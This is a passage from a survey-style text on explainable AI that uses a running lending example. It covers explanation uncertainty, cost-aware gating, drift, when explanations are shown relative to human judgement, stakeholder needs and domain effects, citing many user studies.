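Var(R) = Var(average R for each model) + average of Var(R within each model)

The uncertainty in R, a feature's contribution, has two parts. The first comes from differences between models and the second from rerunning the explainer on the same model. Chen, Yu and colleagues ran LIME only once per model, so their experiment can't separate the two.

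The researchers tested the framework on voltage recordings with 15 types of disturbance, such as a brief drop in voltage. The recordings were simulated, so they knew where each disturbance was. They covered up parts of each recording to see which mattered to the classifier, then measured how much the most important points overlapped with the disturbance, on a scale from 0 to 1. Eight types filled almost the whole recording, so nearly every method scored about 0.997 on them. On the other seven, averaging the importance maps of five networks raised the overlap from 0.2565 for a single network to 0.2985.

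The gain varied with the type of disturbance. Overlap rose from 0.62 to 0.77 for temporary rises in voltage, but fell from 0.65 to 0.60 for brief oscillations. Two methods that sample models with less computation brought practically no improvement. Averaging also lowered the share of total importance inside the disturbance from 17% to 15%.

The benchmark measures how well a map agrees with the physical disturbance, which is not quite the same as how faithfully it shows what the network uses. A network might recognize a voltage drop from its edges alone, and a faithful map would then score badly. The researchers also left the agreement sets for later work, although these may be the easiest summary for a user to read.

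### Deciding when to explain

Calculating many explanations is expensive. On one credit dataset, a single set of SHAP explanations for 9,000 people took Hwang and colleagues about 24 hours on one graphics processor. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose checking the model's epistemic uncertainty first. If it is high, the system either switches to a more thorough explanation method or postpones the explanation. For postponement, the cost relative to explaining everything is

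q = m/d + (1 − ν)

where m is the number of model runs needed to estimate the uncertainty, d is the number needed for an explanation and ν is the share of cases postponed. With 50 runs for the uncertainty, 5,000 for LIME and half the cases postponed, the cost falls to 51%.

The saving is worthwhile only if the uncertain cases are the ones with unreliable explanations. The researchers added noise to cases from three datasets and called an explanation stable if at least 85% of feature pairs kept their order. Their published figures imply the following for a random forest, a model made of many decision trees.

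| Dataset | Stable explanations when explaining everything | Stable explanations after postponing half | Share of all stable explanations lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 64% | 74% | 43% |
| Dry beans | 81% | 99.6% | 39% |
| Rice | 88% | 100% | 43% |

Gating worked well for beans and rice but much less well for wine, where the model was about equally uncertain about most cases. For a neural network explained with LIME, postponing half the wine cases slightly lowered average stability, from 0.747 to 0.725 out of a maximum of 1.

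Mikriukov and colleagues also conclude that low uncertainty indicates faithful explanations, because removing the top-ranked features changed the prediction more when uncertainty was low. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on stability because it compares different cases, and a prediction that the model barely supports may have less room to change even if the explanation is perfect.

A lender would find it hard to defend postponing explanations, because the applicants with unusual records would be the ones left without a reason. Switching to a more thorough method makes more sense in lending.

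### A vote among explanations

*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* extends the idea of a Rashomon set, a group of almost equally good models, to explanations, using many runs of a language model. The runs start from differently worded instructions. In each run, one agent looks at past cases with a random 20% of the features hidden and writes rules for the outcome. A second agent predicts from these rules, and a third uses the errors to revise the instructions for the next round. The system then splits all the explanations into single claims and keeps the claims that appear in more than half of the explanations.

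On data about customers leaving a bank, 10 explanations gave most of the benefit. Accuracy rose from 91.8% with 10 explanations to 92.1% with 50, then stopped improving. The tests of explanation quality levelled off at about the same point.

The paper defines faithfulness as closeness to the true relationships in the data, not to the model. This matters to the refused applicant because a claim that most runs support may describe a relationship that holds for borrowers in general but played no part in the lender's decision.

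Voting can also discard correct information. If only 30% of the runs included the fact that debt counts for less once income reaches 4, the vote would remove it, even though the applicant's friend needs it. And since every run uses the same language model, a mistake the model makes consistently would pass the vote.

### How people react to uncertain explanations

Researchers have tested very little of this on people. *Uncertainty in XAI* (2024), a review of the field, found a lack of studies that show users how uncertain an explanation is.

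Slack and colleagues ran an experiment with 31 people but showed them no intervals, so it didn't test whether seeing intervals helps. The participants tried to name handwritten digits whose most important parts were hidden. They were wrong 30.7% of the time when Bayesian LIME had chosen the parts to hide and 25.7% when ordinary LIME had, which suggests that the Bayesian version found more informative parts. According to the review, hiding the important parts deliberately spoils the explanation, so the result can't show whether the explanation would help anyone.

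Some evidence suggests that people would misread the intervals. In a small study of *FINCH* (2025), a tool that shows how features interact in a single prediction, all the participants were experienced in machine learning, yet one mistook the explanation's uncertainty for the model's uncertainty about its prediction. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), nurses and shift planners saw forecasts with a shaded band for uncertainty. When asked for the most uncertain day, they tended to pick the one where the band peaked or dipped instead of the one where it was widest, and brief instructions did not fix this. Those bands described predictions, but people would probably misread a band around a feature weight in similar ways.

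The most encouraging result comes from *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, which tested a different kind of interval. In its study, 236 people estimated house prices with an AI's help. Those who saw counterfactuals with ranges of values made significantly better estimates than people who saw no explanations, and relied on the AI more often. The paper calls these explanations superior to the other types, but the differences between types were not significant. The ranges also don't express uncertainty, since "any debt up to 1" means that every debt in that range would lead to approval.

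The range from −0.82 to −0.78 covers the weights that further runs of LIME would probably give. An applicant who assumed that the true value lay in this range would expect to have to repay between €1,220 and €1,282, when €1,000 would have been enough.

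## Time: sequences, changing models and the moment of explanation

Paying off €1,000 will get the applicant the loan only if the lender still uses the same formula when the applicant reapplies. In a classification of explanations, "time" can refer to this kind of change in the model, to input that is a sequence, such as two years of bank balances, or to whether the user receives the explanation before or after a particular moment. A method designed for one of these problems usually does not address the others.

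### Predictions made from sequences

Suppose the lender's model used monthly records of income and debt over two years. A feature attribution would then contain 48 numbers, one for each feature in each month. One way to calculate them, which Rojat, Puget and colleagues (2021) describe in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on Time Series Data*, is called gradient × input:

contribution of feature j at step t = x(t, j) × ∂f/∂x(t, j)

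The derivative of the prediction f is the gradient weight described earlier, which this method multiplies by the feature's value.

Another method, class activation mapping, highlights whole stretches of a series. It works on neural networks whose filters slide along the series and respond to patterns such as a sudden drop. For each point in time, the method multiplies each filter's response by that filter's weight for the predicted class and adds the results. The network must average each filter's responses over the whole series just before the final layer.

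Attributions for time series can be hard to read. Schlegel, Oelke and colleagues (2023) note in *Visual Explanations with Attributions and Counterfactuals on Time Series Classification* that a series of 500 points gets 500 relevance scores, and that people can't interpret raw sensor data the way they interpret a photograph. Their tool therefore places the attributions for a whole dataset on a two-dimensional map. An analyst can pick out a misclassified series, edit it and see where it moves.

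Researchers often check an attribution by removing a feature and seeing whether the prediction changes. In a table, they can replace an applicant's debt with a typical debt and still have a plausible applicant. But a month in a sequence gets much of its meaning from the months around it. Suppose a model refuses anyone whose balance ever falls by more than €1,000 in a month, and an approved applicant has a steady balance of €3,000. Setting March's balance to zero creates a fall of €3,000 and leads to a refusal, so March looks decisive. Replacing it with the average of February and April changes nothing, so March looks irrelevant. Deleting March shortens the history and moves every later month one place earlier, which could affect a model that counts months.

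Removing one step at a time can also miss a reason. If a model refuses anyone who has missed a payment, and an applicant missed two, the model still refuses after either one is removed. Both would get a score of zero, although together they are the whole reason. This can happen with the columns of a table too, but neighbouring time steps are especially likely to repeat each other's information. Gradient × input has a further problem if the records show missed payments as 0, because their contribution is then always 0, however much the model relies on them.

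Formal explanations can treat something that did not happen as a reason. Fionda, Ielo and Ricca (2026), in *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces*, apply the abductive and contrastive explanations described earlier to records of events. Temporal logic is a language for rules about order. Their example is a delivery robot with this rule:

G(request → F deliver) ∧ G(low → X charge)

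G means "always", F means "now or later" and X means "at the next moment". The robot must therefore deliver after every request and charge immediately after every low-battery warning. Suppose its record covers two moments. A request arrives at each, the battery is low at the second, and the robot never delivers or charges. Under the paper's definitions, any of these is enough to guarantee that the robot broke the rule:

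- The battery was low at the second moment, when the record ends and no charging can follow.
- A request arrived at the second moment, and no delivery happened then.
- A request arrived at the first moment, and no delivery happened at either moment.

One contrastive explanation is that the record would comply with a delivery at the second moment and no low battery.

Fionda and colleagues tested their program on 3,422 cases from six logs of real processes, including the treatment of sepsis patients. It found a first abductive explanation in 0.09 seconds on average, but found every explanation within the time limit in only about 30% of cases. The sepsis cases it completed had a median of 24 abductive and 50 contrastive explanations, so someone would still have to choose which to show. The method also needs an explicit rule. A lender could use it for a policy on missed payments, but a neural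 network trained on bank records doesn't come with such a rule.

### Why refused now and approved then?

Last year, for incomes below 4, the lender's formula subtracted 0.4 points instead of 1 per €1,000 of debt. The refused applicant had the same income and debt as today, so their score was 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 2.2. That gave a p of 0.55, and the lender approved the loan.

Today's feature attribution (income +3, debt −2) is correct, but it doesn't explain why the lender refused an applicant it approved last year. Last year's model gave debt a weight of 0.4, which can't be recovered from today's model alone. To explain the change, the lender has to keep the old model and run both on the same figures. Debt lowered the score by 0.8 points last year and lowers it by 2 points now, which accounts for the whole drop of 1.2.

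The answer is less tidy if the applicant has changed as well. Suppose their debt rose from 1.5 to 2 over the year.

| | Score under last year's model | Score under this year's model |
|---|---|---|
| Debt of 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Debt of 2 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

The score fell by 1.4. If we change the debt first and then the model, the debt accounts for 0.2 of the fall and the model for 1.2. In the opposite order, the debt accounts for 0.5 and the model for 0.9. Averaging the two orders, as Shapley values do, gives 0.35 for the debt and 1.05 for the model. The four scores are more useful to the applicant than any of these splits, because they show that last year's model would have approved the applicant at either level of debt and this year's would refuse at both.

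A change of model can also invalidate good advice. Last year, the lender refused a customer who earned 3 and owed 3, and correctly explained that a debt of 2.5 would be low enough. The customer paid off €500 and reapplied this year, but the new model gives them a score of 0.5, lower than the 1.8 they had before paying. A counterfactual explanation therefore needs a date and, ideally, a promise from the lender to honour it for a stated period.

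### Drift and changing explanations

The lender may have changed its formula because conditions changed. In data drift, the inputs change but their relationship to the outcome does not, as when more people with large debts apply. In concept drift, that relationship changes, as when interest rates rise and people with the same debts default more often. The model changes only when someone retrains or edits it, which they may do for reasons other than drift.

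Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, studied data drift in a public dataset of transactions. Ozechi trained a fraud detector on the earliest 60% of them and divided the rest into four periods. Between 54% and 70% of the features had shifted in each period, but tests found no significant concept drift. To measure faithfulness, Ozechi replaced the five features an explanation ranked highest with typical values and calculated the relative change in the detector's score:

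|f(x′) − f(x)| / |f(x)|

Here x is the original transaction and x′ the altered one. A larger change means the explanation picked out features that matter more to the detector.

Ozechi retrained the detector on newer data and found that the features identified by the original detector's explanations changed the new detector's score only 72% to 77% as much as those identified by the new detector's own explanations. The features from the original explanations still had about 14 to 16 times the effect of randomly chosen features. Ozechi recommends generating new explanations after every model update.

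That is sensible advice, but drift may not be the main reason for it. The shortfall was already 25% in the first period and hardly grew afterwards. Detectors of this type build their trees at random, so two of them trained on the same data would also produce somewhat different explanations. The study doesn't report how large that difference would be.

Ozechi also found that the measured faithfulness of the original detector's own explanations fell by 9% over the four periods. The explanations may not have become worse. The detector's attributions were spread over more features by the end, so the top five would have accounted for less even in a perfect explanation.

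Other researchers compare explanations from different dates to detect or describe change. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) extracts rules from decision trees trained in different periods and measures how similar their feature importances are. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) uses statistical tests to detect when a model's performance has changed and identify the features involved.

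Similar importances don't guarantee similar decisions. *From drift to adaptation to the failed ml model* (2026) reports that, despite drift, the order of SHAP importances in an industrial model stayed nearly the same after an update, although their sizes varied. In the lender's model, income also contributes more than debt in both years. The cosine similarity between the applicant's two attributions, (3, −0.8) and (3, −2), is 0.95 out of a possible 1, but the decision changed from approval to refusal.

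Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, argues that most explanation methods assume fixed data and a fixed model, and can become outdated or misleading when either changes. Many attempts to fix this simply repeat a static method at intervals. Stefanowski describes two projects that track the explanations themselves:

- The first represents a model by prototypes, or typical cases, and measures how far they move and how many cases end up with a different prototype. On artificial and real data, these measures helped to detect drift.
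- The second groups similar cases that need the same change to get a different prediction. It then follows each group's position and the direction of that change over time.

The second project compares directions by cosine similarity, which would miss what the lender did. For a group that earns 3 and owes 3.5, the required cut in debt rose from €1,000 last year to €2,500 this year. Both cuts are in the same direction, so their similarity is 1. To detect the increase, someone would also have to compare the sizes of the changes.

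Stefanowski points out that existing measures of explanation quality apply to single points in time. As with the jump at an income of 4, a stability score could be higher for the wrong explanation. Here, that would be one that kept the debt contribution at −0.8 after the model changed. A better measure would check whether explanations change when the model does and stay the same when it doesn't. Both projects also mainly serve people who maintain models. Stefanowski's paper reports no test of whether these explanations help users understand a change.

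### Before or after the user's own judgement

*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) defines an explanation's timing by whether it comes before, during or after the event it explains. It calls explanations that come before the event "ante-hoc" and those that come after it "post-hoc". Rojat and colleagues instead use "ante-hoc" for models that are explainable by design and "post-hoc" for methods applied after training. The two distinctions are independent, so the lender could send its readable formula to the applicant a month after the refusal, or show LIME weights to a loan officer before any decision.

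It may also matter whether the officer sees the explanation before forming their own view. People who see advice first may anchor on it, adjusting too little from that starting point. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested ways to prevent this. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time suggested a replacement and explained it. Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, while others first had to decide for themselves, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

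When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately chose the ingredient it suggested 64% of the time and the right one 8% of the time. For people who saw the suggestion later, the figures were 48% and 27%. People without AI chose the right ingredient 49% of the time. Across all questions, however, the delay made no significant difference to accuracy. The three kinds of delay also didn't differ significantly from each other, so the experiment can't show that deciding first works better than just waiting.

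Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, found instead that deciding before seeing an AI's prediction increased overreliance, raising the odds of accepting a wrong prediction by about 58%. They asked 298 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out, with a simulated AI that was wrong in 4 of 15 cases. Half decided first and could then revise their answer, and half saw the AI's prediction immediately. Within each half, some people also saw the three features that best supported the prediction, but these explanations had no significant effect on overreliance.

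The difference between the tasks may explain the conflict. The AI in the meal study made mistakes by overlooking an ingredient that people could see in the photograph. Nobody could check by eye whether a student would drop out, so a first guess gave people less reason to reject the AI's answer. But four wrong predictions are a small sample, and Spillner and colleagues didn't test whether this was the reason.

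Explanations slightly raised trust in the AI among people who decided first (3.34 with explanations and 3.20 without, on a five-point scale), but slightly lowered it among those who saw the AI's prediction immediately (3.09 with and 3.25 without). Many experiments ask for a first answer only to see whether advice changes it, a design that *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) calls the judge-advisor system. Papantonis and Belle's income experiment used this design, so its results may not apply to an office where the model's advice is on the screen from the start.

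Evidence from medicine is also mixed. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists, who agreed with an AI less often when they had made a provisional diagnosis first. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three methods meant to make them think before accepting advice did not reduce bias. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians scored 85% when they consulted an AI first and 82% when they consulted it second, but the difference was not significant. On final diagnoses and next steps, they scored 8.9 percentage points higher when they consulted it first. The AI alone scored 87%, so anything that made clinicians follow it more would probably have raised their scores.

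Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested showing AI advice only when it contradicted the user's first answer. Their 86 participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. Overall accuracy was about the same as when people saw the advice immediately, but they accepted wrong advice in 0.9% of decisions rather than 2.1%. However, in another 1.9%, their first answer already matched the AI's mistake, so no advice appeared and they had no second chance to notice the mistake.

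Most of these experiments delay the advice and any explanation together, so they can't isolate the effect of the explanation's timing. Another experiment by Kokje and colleagues comes closer. Its 77 participants always saw the AI's verdict immediately, but the AI's similarity score for the two faces appeared either with the verdict or only on request. Overall accuracy again didn't differ significantly. People requested the score in 12.6% of cases, and in those cases they followed the AI less often, even when it was right. Kokje and colleagues think people requested the score when they already doubted the verdict, so the doubt may have lowered agreement more than the delay did.

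## Intended use and domain: who needs the explanation, and for what

An explanation's intended use is the decision it should inform, and the right time to give the explanation depends on that decision. A loan officer can use an explanation before approving or refusing a loan, while a refused applicant needs one afterwards to decide whether to pay off debt, appeal or try another lender.

### Four people and one formula

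The lender's formula raises a different question for each person who has to deal with it.

| Person | Decision | Uncertain about | Scope | View | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Whether to pay off debt | What would bring an approval | Local | Black box | A refusal rather than an approval |
| Loan officer | Whether to follow the model | Whether this applicant would repay | Local | Black box | The model's answer rather than the officer's own |
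| Developer | Whether to change the formula | Where it treats people oddly | Global | White box | Two applicants with similar figures |
| Regulator | Whether to take action against the lender | Whether the stated reasons are the real ones | Global, plus a sample of single refusals | White box | Two applicants who differ only in, say, sex |

The most useful explanation for the applicant is that a debt of 1 would have been low enough. This doesn't help the officer, who needs evidence about repayment, such as a confidence figure checked against real outcomes.

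The developer should worry about the abrupt change in decisions at an income of €4,000 a month. The lender refuses someone who earns €3,990 a month and owes €2,000, but approves someone who earns €4,000 and owes €10,000. An explanation of either decision would look reasonable on its own.

One person can also have several uses for an explanation. For example, an applicant who suspects discrimination has the same question as the regulator. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) therefore classifies uses instead of people.

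### Six uses and what people want from each

Their list, which builds on the interviews behind the XAI question bank, has six uses:

- model improvement, such as finding and fixing errors
- capability assessment, or learning what a system can and can't do before relying on it
- decision support
- adapting control, or adjusting how a system works with one's own data
- domain learning, or learning about the subject itself, such as why borrowers default
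- auditing, such as checking that a model complies with the law

The refused applicant has no obvious place here, because the list leaves out contesting a decision.

Liao and colleagues asked 35 specialists in explainable AI to rate how important 12 qualities of an explanation were for each use, on a five-point scale. Each specialist considered one of five applications: investment, loans, hiring, medical diagnosis or the risk of reoffending. Another 32 crowd workers with investing experience then rated the same qualities, but only for an investment application. The table gives the average ratings of both groups combined for five of the qualities, except that only specialists gave ratings for the use "model improvement".

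| Use | Faithful | Stable | States the model's uncertainty | Complete | Easy to understand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model improvement | 4.61 | 4.27 | 4.24 | 3.67 | 3.94 |
| Capability assessment | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.24 | 3.45 | 4.24 |
| Decision support | 4.22 | 3.88 | 4.31 | 3.34 | 4.07 |
| Adapting control | 4.31 | 4.09 | 4.34 | 3.76 | 3.72 |
| Domain learning | 4.24 | 4.27 | 4.03 | 4.04 | 4.19 |
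| Auditing | 4.66 | 3.97 | 4.06 | 4.28 | 3.60 |

Participants wanted faithful explanations for every use, but most of all for auditing and model improvement. Ratings for completeness varied the most, by almost a point between decision support and auditing, while ratings for stating uncertainty hardly varied. Participants also gave high ratings for every use to information about an explanation's own limits, which Liao and colleagues say few methods provide. Novelty, brevity and agreement with what the user already knows were generally rated near the bottom.

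The two groups disagreed about personalization. For adapting control, crowd workers rated it 4.09 and specialists 2.94.

The type of application made no significant difference to the specialists' ratings. But with only about seven specialists per application, the survey could detect only very large differences between lending and medicine. The evidence that the specialists' priorities depend on the use is moderate (p = 0.038), and the published F statistic for this result seems to be a misprint, because the same value is given for another test with a different p-value.

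Liao and colleagues suggest using the ratings as weights. A designer would score each kind of explanation on each quality, multiply the scores by the ratings for the intended use, and add up the results. Suppose the lender is choosing between its full formula, which scores 1 for faithfulness, 1 for completeness and 0 for ease, and the sentence "Your debt is too high for your income", which scores 0.5, 0 and 1. The formula gets the higher total for all six uses, including auditing (8.94 to 5.93) and decision support (7.56 to 6.18). The ratings are too close together to change which explanation scores higher very often.

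The survey also recorded opinions, not behaviour, as Liao and colleagues acknowledge. No later experiment seems to have tested whether explanations chosen by these ratings work better.

### Two meanings of "domain"

Researchers use "domain" for both the form of the data and the field in which people use the model. Suppose the lender replaced its income and debt figures with scanned bank statements. The field would still be credit, and the applicant would still want to know how to get the loan. But the data would be images, so the explanation might be a heatmap over a statement instead of weights for the two figures.

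The form of the data determines what counts as a feature, and therefore which methods work well.

| Form | A feature is | Typical difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Table | A named column, such as debt | Columns interact, and some hold numbers while others hold categories |
| Image | A pixel or a patch of pixels | One pixel means nothing to a reader, and the smallest change that alters the prediction may be invisible |
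| Text | A word or phrase | Meaning depends on how words relate to each other |
| Time series | A value at one moment, or a whole stretch | Patterns recur and can involve several signals at once |

*Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications* (Di Martino and Delmastro, 2022) points out that researchers developed most explanation methods for images or text. Methods for time series mostly adapt these, and may miss recurring patterns or links between signals.

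The stakes, the law and what users already know all depend on the field. In the United States, lenders must tell applicants they refuse the principal reasons for the decision, but a car manufacturer does not have to give its reasons for declining to pay for a repair after the warranty has expired.

Even where the law requires reasons, it may not settle which explanation is good enough. According to Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, the reasons a US lender gives must accurately reflect the basis of the model's decision, but measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these measures are

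sufficiency = s(whole file) − s(only the stated reason)

comprehensiveness = s(whole file) − s(everything except the stated reason)

Here s is the model's probability of refusal. A faithful reason should have a low sufficiency score, because it nearly accounts for the refusal by itself, and a high comprehensiveness score, because the refusal becomes less likely without it. Suppose a larger lender's model gives these probabilities:

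| Problems in the file | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|
| Missed payments, low income and high debt | 0.99 |
| Missed payments only | 0.90 |
| Low income only | 0.60 |
| Missed payments and high debt | 0.90 |
| Low income and high debt | 0.95 |

An applicant has all three problems. If the lender names missed payments as the reason, sufficiency is 0.09 and comprehensiveness is 0.04. If it names low income, sufficiency is 0.39 and comprehensiveness is 0.09. Missed payments are therefore the more faithful reason when measured by sufficiency, but low income is more faithful when measured by comprehensiveness.

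Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of the notice and the rules that govern it must determine the choice between such measures. They apply this to a US bank's proposed procedure for selecting reasons, and find that the legal setting supports some of the bank's choices but does not settle others.

### The same explanations in two fields

The best-known experiments on the effect of domain are in *Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021). They tested whether explanations help people understand a model, recognize when it is uncertain, and trust it when it is right but not when it is wrong. In one, 782 people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 people predicted whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area of forest. People felt they knew more about reoffending than about forests.

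Each person worked through 32 cases, some of which the model was confident about and some not. They made a prediction, saw the model's prediction and then gave a final answer. One group saw no explanation. The others saw one of four kinds:

- the importance of each feature to the model
- the contribution of each feature to the prediction
- similar cases
- a counterfactual

For the forest predictions, many of the explanations achieved none of the three goals. For the reoffending predictions, feature contributions achieved more of them, while counterfactuals did not seem to improve how well people's trust matched the model's reliability. A follow-up, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found that feature contributions kept this advantage with a more complex model. This is useful because most earlier experiments on people used simple models (Ma, 2024, *Towards Human-centered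 Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*).

The results fit Chen and colleagues' argument that people need some intuition about a task before an explanation can show them where a model errs. Someone who reads that a defendant's age raised the prediction can ask whether that makes sense, but few people can do the same for a forest's elevation. Two fields are not enough to isolate the effect of knowledge, though, because reoffending is also a moral question and people may have paid more attention to it. Participants also rated their own knowledge, so the results may not apply to judges or foresters.

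### Experts and beginners

Some newer results seem to point the other way. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who could not solve a problem themselves were much better at judging the AI's answers when they saw arguments for and against, a summary of the AI's reasoning, or the full reasoning than when they saw the answer alone. Sun found that people rated explanations of an AI's verdict on a claim as more useful than no explanation only when they knew nothing about the claim.

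The difference may come from what the explanations contain. A written argument can supply facts the reader lacks, while a feature weight helps only readers who can judge whether that feature should matter. Sun also measured how useful people found the explanations, and a beginner may find a misleading explanation useful.

Beginners often accept too much bad advice from AI, while experts often reject too much good advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes this pattern as systematic. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) also found it when comparing experienced tutors with people who had no tutoring experience. The beginners followed the AI more, which made them more accurate overall but more likely to copy its mistakes. Neither of the two kinds of explanation the study tested significantly improved performance.

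Experts and laypeople also seem to judge explanations differently. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023), participants did tasks such as diagnosing a collapsed lung and telling male from female monarch butterflies. Experts' trust in a model depended on whether its explanations agreed with what they already knew. Laypeople's trust tended to depend on whether the explanations were faithful to the model, though not all of those results were statistically significant. An experienced loan officer, for example, might trust a false explanation that attributes a refusal to debt over a true one that attributes it to a postcode. Participants in the survey by Liao and colleagues rated agreement with existing knowledge as one of the least important qualities of an explanation, so people's stated preferences may be a poor guide to what makes them trust a model.

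Expertise may also affect which scope is best. According to the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, experts in a field rely more on global explanations and less on local ones, because they can often decide from the raw data. The survey treats knowledge of AI as a separate kind of expertise. The lender's developer may know a lot about AI but little about lending, while the opposite may be true of the loan officer.

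Workers interviewed for *From Tool to Agent* (2026) said that explanations detailed enough to guide trainees slow experts down. One worker sketched a separate design for each group.

### Explanations without reasons

Beginners may not notice when an explanation is placebic, meaning that it has the form of a reason but adds no information. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compares placebic explanations with actionable ones, which people can use in later decisions.

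Their participants were crowd workers who practised chess puzzles about forks (attacks on two pieces at once) and pins (attacks on a piece that shields a more valuable one). After a wrong move, an AI recommended the right one. One group received no explanation and another a placebic one, such as "This move is the most advantageous." The third received an actionable one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." Everyone then solved up to five test puzzles without help. The score for each puzzle was

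score = 1/√(moves × seconds)

| Explanation | Practice score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Placebic | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Actionable | 0.126 | 0.129 |

For a puzzle solved in the minimum of two moves, a score of 0.129 corresponds to about 30 seconds and 0.102 to about 48 seconds. Actionable explanations were significantly better than placebic ones (p = 0.024) but not significantly better than no explanation. The analysis seems to treat every puzzle attempt as independent, but the 70 people included made about three attempts each, so the p-value overstates the evidence.

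The three groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction, and people did not rate the actionable explanations as more explanatory. These results suggest that satisfaction ratings would not have identified the explanations that taught people the most. Shymanski and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that any coherent explanation satisfies people equally, whatever its quality. But the group without explanations was about as satisfied as the others, so there was no placebo effect on satisfaction.

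The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, and the actionable ones are about chess rather than how the AI chose its move. "This forks the king and rook" would teach a beginner just as much if the AI had picked the move for another reason. For domain learning, an explanation may therefore only need to be correct about the subject, even though participants in the 2022 survey rated faithfulness to the model at 4.24 for this use.

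### Whether use and domain are enough to choose

*Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions* (Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues, 2024) tests whether use and domain determine the right explanation, so that a designer could look it up in a table like the one at the start of this section. The study took place at the car manufacturer BMW, where a model recommends what share of a repair bill the company should pay as goodwill after the warranty has expired. The researchers asked 36 people how useful they would find several kinds of explanation: 16 who use the recommendations, 12 who build the system and 8 who check it from a business perspective.

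The typical answer in all three groups was that every kind of explanation would be useful, whether local or global and whether it used weights, rules, examples or counterfactuals. The people who build and check the system were the most enthusiastic about local feature weights, although they might have been expected to prefer a global view. In a later survey that offered four designs, about half of all respondents chose a text that lists the main reasons for and against paying and compares the recommendation with the amount the car dealer requested.

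These were opinions about sample explanations at one company, and people who agree that every explanation is useful haven't shown which they prefer. Still, the results give little support to the idea that each role needs its own kind of explanation. The popular text may have worked for all three groups because they all wanted to know why the model recommended a different amount from the one requested.

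The best explanation can also vary between cases when the use, field and form of data stay the same. *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* tested three kinds of explanation on people who used an AI to identify mushrooms from photographs. Showing similar examples improved decisions the most overall, but the effects varied by mushroom. Explanations seemed especially effective when they gave people a reason to doubt a particular classification.

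Whether people can check the AI's advice may matter more than the domain. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) sorts earlier experiments, including Wang and Yin's, by whether the explanation let people verify the advice, and finds that explanations rarely help a person and an AI do better together than either would alone. For example, someone shown a photograph of a similar mushroom can check the AI's advice by eye, but a loan officer shown how much weight the AI gave to debt still can't check whether the applicant will repay.

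Use and domain can still rule explanations out. A lender can't send an applicant a heatmap of a table with two columns, and a regulator can't audit a formula from one counterfactual. The choice among the remaining explanations depends on the person and the case. The applicant who earns 1 and owes 2, whom the lender would refuse even with no debt, has the same use, field and form of data as the original applicant. But in the nearest counterfactual that changes only income, they would have to earn four times as much. They would learn more from the rule that the lender refuses anyone who earns less than €2,000 a month, whatever they owe.

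## How the categories are used to compare evaluations

Reviewers collect many studies and sort them into categories based on properties such as scope, structure and type of user, because no single experiment can show whether local explanations generally help people more than global ones, or rules more than weights. If studies in one category consistently show a benefit and studies in another don't, the difference in category may explain the difference in results.

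### How a review works

A review of this kind has five steps:

1. Search for papers and discard those that fail a written set of criteria.
2. Code each remaining study, which means recording its category on every dimension.
3. Record what the researchers measured and what they found.
4. Compare the studies within a cell, meaning those that share a category on every dimension.
5. Compare cells that differ on one dimension.

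For example, a reviewer would code the first insulin experiment by van der Waa and colleagues as local, with rules and examples as the structures and lay people as the users. The reviewer would need two entries for the result, because rules helped people name the deciding factor but did not help them predict the system's advice.

The fourth step requires cells that contain several studies, but few do. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) classifies 312 papers, each introducing an explanation method, along six dimensions: the kind of data (9 categories), explanation (14), problem (4), model (6), task (4) and method (3). These dimensions give 36,288 possible cells. Many of the combinations make no sense, and a paper can belong to several cells, but data and explanation alone give 126. Reviewers therefore usually compare studies on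 one or two dimensions and let the rest vary.

Coding also requires judgement. Two of Nauta and colleagues' reviewers independently decided whether each of 81 papers belonged in the review, and they agreed on 68. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The reviewers agreed on 84% of the 81 papers, and the published kappa of 0.625 implies that they would have agreed on about 57% by chance. The first reviewer was unsure about most of the 81, so agreement on the others was probably higher. These figures cover only the decision to include a paper, and choosing among 14 kinds of explanation may well be harder.

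### What the main reviews cover

Nauta and colleagues searched the titles of papers at twelve AI conferences from 2014 to 2020. Besides the six dimensions for methods, they coded evaluations by twelve properties of a good explanation, which they call the Co-12:

- Content: correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity, contrastivity and covariate complexity (how complicated the features in the explanation are)
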